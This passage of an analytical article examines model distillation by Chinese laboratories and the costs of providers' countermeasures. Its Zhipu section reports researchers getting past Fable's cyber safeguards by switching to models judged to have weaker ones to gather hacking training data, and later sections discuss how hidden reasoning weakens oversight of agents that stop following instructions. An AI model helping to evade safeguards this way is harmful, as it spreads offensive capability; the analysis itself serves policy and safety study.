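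Another Interconnects article, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, disputes the size of the effect. It calls the number of exchanges a crude measure, because using a teacher's outputs to improve a student is a research problem, and outputs from some teachers unexpectedly make the student worse. Mu and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale, when a copy trained on more answers was less useful.

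This objection is harder for the companies to answer with the evidence they have published. The totals show how much data the laboratories took, and the student experiments show that full traces usually teach more than summaries. Neither measures how much weaker the released models would have been without American teachers. A better experiment would train three students from the same base model. One would learn from a closed frontier model's answers to harmless questions, one from an open-weight model's answers to the same questions, and one would get the same amount of further training without a teacher. Testing all three for dangerous abilities would show how much the closed teacher added, and how much of that a laboratory couldn't have got from an open-weight teacher.

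### Zhipu and Fable

Anthropic's September report describes a case in which safeguards built to prevent misuse hindered extraction. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu researchers used public data on software vulnerabilities to write hacking challenges, and set out to collect a leading model's solutions as training material. They started with Anthropic's Fable, but its cyber safeguards degraded the results so much that they eventually stopped using it.

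Fable's safeguards are meant to stop people from getting help with attacks. They also worked against Zhipu because a distiller who wants examples of an ability has to ask the model to use it. A filter that blocks a criminal's request for help exploiting a program will block the same request from a laboratory collecting training data, even if nobody has identified the laboratory or linked its accounts. In this respect, the safeguards protect the model from extraction, which reverses the usual security argument.

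According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees continued the project by switching to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. GLM-5.3 turned out to be very good at hacking, though nobody outside Zhipu can say how much of that ability came from this data. Fable's safeguards protected that model but didn't stop Zhipu from using an older Claude model to grade answers.

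Anthropic concludes that other developers and hosting companies need similar defences, because otherwise distillers will move to the least protected model. The episode supports that conclusion if Anthropic's account is accurate.

A misuse filter also covers only the subjects it was built for. If dangerous abilities do carry over from harmless exchanges, Zhipu could have improved its model's hacking ability by collecting Fable's answers about ordinary programming. Hidden reasoning and limits on volume are more relevant to that route than a cyber filter is.

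### What the measures cost other people

Anthropic reports that its extraction classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, but extraction attempts are probably rare too. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an attempt and that the classifier catches 99 percent of them. Out of a million requests, it would block 990 attempts and, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, 999 legitimate requests. About half of the blocked requests would therefore be legitimate. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards that meet the 0.1 percent standard, so customers would also pay for legitimate requests that were blocked. Accounts that keep triggering the classifier face tighter usage limits.

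Tying the reasoning to an unedited conversation burdens software developers, because many applications shorten old messages or trim tool output to save space. With GPT-6.2, such an edit makes the model discard its later reasoning and think again, which adds delay and expense and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without rewriting it, or to shorten it with OpenAI's own tool. Anthropic's change also required some developers to rewrite their software. Businesses now need OpenAI's approval to resell direct access to its models.

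Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder to train a student model on it, but also makes it harder for customers to supervise AI agents, which is another kind of safety. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. The trace isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and a customer who can't see it may notice only after the agent has caused damage. A summary can still give some warning if it includes the step that went wrong.

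Outside researchers have similar difficulties. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out some closed models because those models provide too little information about their outputs. Someone studying whether a copy of Claude makes a good surrogate would have to collect thousands of answers and train a model on them, which could closely resemble the behaviour the new systems detect. Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts and security research programmes, because distillers had been using these routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

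Providers could reduce this drawback by letting vetted researchers distil a model for study, with a fixed number of queries and a ban on publishing the resulting weights. Providers would also learn whether a small set of ordinary answers makes jailbreaks transfer better. They need to know this, and their own publications don't measure it, only how much reasoning distillers can still take.
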